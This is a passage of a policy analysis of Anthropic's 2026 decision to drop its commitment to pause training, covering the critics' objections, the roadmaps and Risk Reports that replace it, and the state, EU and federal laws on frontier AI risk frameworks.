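Anthropic removed its commitment to pause training on 24 February 2026, without ever having reached the point where it would have had to pause. Its public reason was a collective action problem. Anthropic argued that if one developer stopped to build safeguards while others carried on without them, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the responsible developer would lose its ability to do safety research. The company conceded that this had not yet happened but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

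Jared Kaplan told reporters that Anthropic felt it "wouldn't actually help anyone" for the company to stop training while competitors pressed ahead (Fortune, 2026). Fortune judged that the new policy left Anthropic significantly less constrained by its own rules.

Karnofsky, who had been pushing for the change for about a year, also wanted it because the consequences of crossing a threshold were distorting the assessment of whether a model had crossed it. Everyone involved knew that declaring a model past CBRN-4 or AI R&D-5 could do the company great damage with little visible public benefit. He felt enormous pressure to find that models lacked the relevant abilities, or that safeguards were on track. He doesn't think Anthropic made any unreasonable calls as a result.

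He also doubts that a pause would work as a warning, because Anthropic would probably have to stop long before it could persuade anyone else that its models were dangerous, and would look deluded. Some competitors not far behind would treat the pause as an opportunity. He argues that a proposal for everyone to slow down is more credible from the leader of a race than from a dropout. He can imagine circumstances in which pausing alone would be right, and has described them in a private document, but he has little confidence that anyone could write them into a rule in advance.

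Events in November 2026 fit his account of the incentives. Anthropic determined that it had met its research threshold 259 days after it dropped the pause. Under version 2.2, finding that it had reached AI R&D-5 would have triggered the pause on training and required at least ASL-4 security, which Anthropic did not have in August. Under the new policy, the finding came with goals that Anthropic had already set for itself. A company facing a long pause might well have found grounds to wait for more evidence.

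This is suggestive but not conclusive. Anthropic's models had improved a great deal by November, the old and new thresholds are defined differently, and a company selling shares has its own reasons to disclose risks. The same events also support the critics, because they suggest that the old commitment would have started to bind within nine months of its removal. Many of its supporters had wanted it to slow development at that point.

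### The objections

Few of the critics wanted Anthropic to keep the old rule as written. Oliver Habryka called it "obviously unworkable" and agreed that Anthropic was right to abandon it. He objects that Anthropic broke a promise and thinks it should be held to account. He says employees told him on more than a dozen occasions that the policy bound the company, and some said Anthropic was ready to pause if it could not withstand state-backed hackers. They used these assurances to answer people who objected to Anthropic's part in the AI race.

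Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) collected these exchanges in his blog post *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. He credits Anthropic with announcing the change before it had to break the rule, but thinks the experiment in voluntary self-restraint is over and the new promises are only statements of intent. Anthropic had always reserved the right to lower its safeguards if a competitor moved first. He reads the new policy as showing that Anthropic is now willing to be the first to cross a dangerous threshold, unless others have explicitly agreed not to.

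Karnofsky observes that governments find it easier to require what companies already do. Mowshowitz also uses this point against him, arguing that a leading company that stops promising to pause makes it harder for any government to require a pause. Karnofsky answers that no frontier company would have paused on its own for long anyway, so regulators should know that they cannot leave pausing to the companies. Both can be right, because the old promise was probably a poor guide to what Anthropic would do but still gave lawmakers an example to copy.

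Drake Thomas, an Anthropic employee quoted by Mowshowitz, defends the new version as an improvement but says that many employees, himself included, showed poor judgement in presenting the early policy as much more ironclad than it turned out to be. He also says that staff had wide access to discussion of something like version 3 as early as January 2025, and to near-final drafts for at least three months before its release. If so, people at Anthropic were already reconsidering the commitment to pause while the company was preparing ASL-3, which makes the 2025 activation weaker evidence that the company would have let a harder requirement stop it.

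Chris Painter of METR thought Anthropic was moving into triage because methods for assessing and reducing risk were not keeping up with the models. A threshold that can halt development creates a single moment when people must make a decision. He feared that without such a threshold, there would be a "frog-boiling" effect, in which danger increases slowly and nothing sets off an alarm.

*The MisAnthropic Statement* was published on 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic first sold shares to the public in a sale that raised more than $81 billion. It says that Anthropic warns that self-improving AI could escape human control "yet races to build it first", and that the company has "quietly weakened its safety pledges". The Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy organisation, led the effort, which had more than 1,000 signatories by 24 November, according to Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026)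 in *AISN #86*.

The word "quietly" is unfair to version 3.0, which Anthropic explained publicly at length, but it fits the spring 2025 edits fairly well. The statement doesn't argue whether a lone pause would help, and its signatories would struggle to agree on that, since they include the founders of two groups that campaign for a pause and Guillaume Verdon, who became a leading advocate of accelerating AI under the name Beff Jezos. The statement does identify a conflict of interest that complicates Karnofsky's argument, because the company that judges whether pausing alone would do any good now has public shareholders who would bear the cost of a pause.

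Williams and Freund disliked the change at first but later came to support it. They still think that dropping the pause makes Anthropic more likely to deploy models with unacceptable risks. But they doubt that it would ever have paused, and they prefer that it drop the commitment openly rather than evade it later. They criticize Anthropic for not acting on its own reasoning. If only collective action can keep the risk down, they argue, the company should campaign harder for regulation. They also think it could have made undemanding commitments that depend on nobody else, such as minimum staffing for its safety goals or requiring the Board's approval to release models above a certain capability level.

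Their position seems the most convincing on the evidence so far, but it assumes that other developers will not slow down, which became less certain in 2026. In June Anthropic argued that the world should have the option to slow or temporarily pause frontier development, according to Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*. In September Dario Amodei published an essay urging companies to slow down because models were advancing faster than safeguards and governance. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the four biggest laboratories endorsed a slower pace within nine hours on a Saturday. Policymakers' reactions were mixed, according to White's *AI leaders support call to slow pace of frontier development*.

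Endorsing a slowdown does not itself slow development. A joint slowdown would help in a way that one developer's pause could not, because it would give every developer more warning time, and none would fall behind by waiting for its safeguards.

### What roadmaps and Risk Reports put in its place

Version 3.0 replaced the threat of a pause with public reporting. Anthropic must now publish a Frontier Safety Roadmap, which lists goals for security, alignment, safeguards and policy, and must publicly grade its own progress. One goal in the first roadmap was to keep central records of all Anthropic's critical AI development and use AI to search them for threats from staff or AI systems. Another was a "regulatory ladder", a set of proposals for laws that get stricter as the risk rises.

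Anthropic says the roadmap's goals are "not hard commitments". It may revise them, but it promises to try not to weaken them merely because it has failed to meet them. Karnofsky thinks embarrassment, annoyed managers and poor performance reviews will still push people to meet them. He believes the old policy motivated people mostly because everyone knew that a goal was public and that the leadership supported it. He admits it is an open question whether the roadmap will work as well.

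The change removes the release delay, but the safeguards are still late. In the earlier example, they were ready 43 days after the model. Without a gate, the company doesn't have to wait those 43 days and can use or sell the model with incomplete protection. A roadmap helps only if it leads the company to start work on the safeguards earlier.

Risk Reports are meant to make such gaps visible. Anthropic must explain how its protections compare with what it recommends for the industry, and why it thinks the benefits of going ahead justify the risk. Williams and Freund note that if the decision rests partly on the argument that competitors are creating similar risks anyway, the Board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the report. Under version 2.2, both bodies only had to be informed of release decisions. The reports can also cover models that Anthropic uses only internally, which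 is an improvement for research automation because a release gate doesn't cover those models.

Some evidence suggests that having to explain decisions in writing changes behaviour. Karnofsky says that after the 2025 safeguards report, staff who wanted to relax a filter were often reminded that they would have to explain it in the next update. But a Risk Report appears every three to six months. With a new generation every 44 days, two to four generations would pass between reports, so Anthropic would need to publish interim updates to describe a risk before taking it.

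Anthropic also sets the goals, judges the results and decides what to redact. Williams and Freund accept that few organisations could yet do a full outside review, but think a promise to work with such organisations would encourage people to found them.

### Does the law make any of this binding?

The Responsible Scaling Policy is voluntary, but California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the European Union's AI Act, with its Code of Practice, now require leading developers to publish frameworks for managing catastrophic risk. These laws grew partly out of policies like Anthropic's. Developers are expected to follow the frameworks they publish, which could have turned the old promise to pause into a legal duty.

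Anthropic deals with legal requirements in documents separate from its better-known policy, mainly its Frontier Compliance Framework. In October 2026, the AI safety advocate Nathan Calvin complained that the framework was weaker and contained no binding provisions on internal deployments. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Amodei replied publicly, defending both the framework and version 3.0 as necessary for flexibility. If Calvin is right, the framework has no binding rules for the use of AI that matters most for research automation.

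State law covers some of this reporting. Williams and Freund find that Risk Reports contain broadly what SB 53 calls for in its quarterly reports on catastrophic risk and what the EU's Code calls for in its safety and security reports. Anthropic would therefore still have to assess these risks if it stopped following its own policy. But a duty to report a danger does not oblige a company to stop development, and neither state sets a research automation threshold.

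The EU's Code comes closest to making development conditional on safety. A developer that signs it commits to continue developing, selling or using a model only if it has determined that the systemic risks are acceptable. "Developing" and "using" include training and internal work, so the commitment as written covers more than Anthropic's 2025 policy did. But the developer makes that determination by its own criteria. An official who wanted to stop a training run would have to show that the developer's judgement was wrong, and would face the same kind of ambiguous evidence that kept Anthropic from deciding whether Claude Opus 4 was dangerous.

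Federal law could loosen these duties. A leaked draft bill that Anthropic had shared with Congress would have overridden significant parts of state law. Calvin thought it also set an enormously high bar for the government to block a dangerous system. Mowshowitz found it stronger than a rival bill in some respects and weaker in others, and was not sure it was better than passing nothing.
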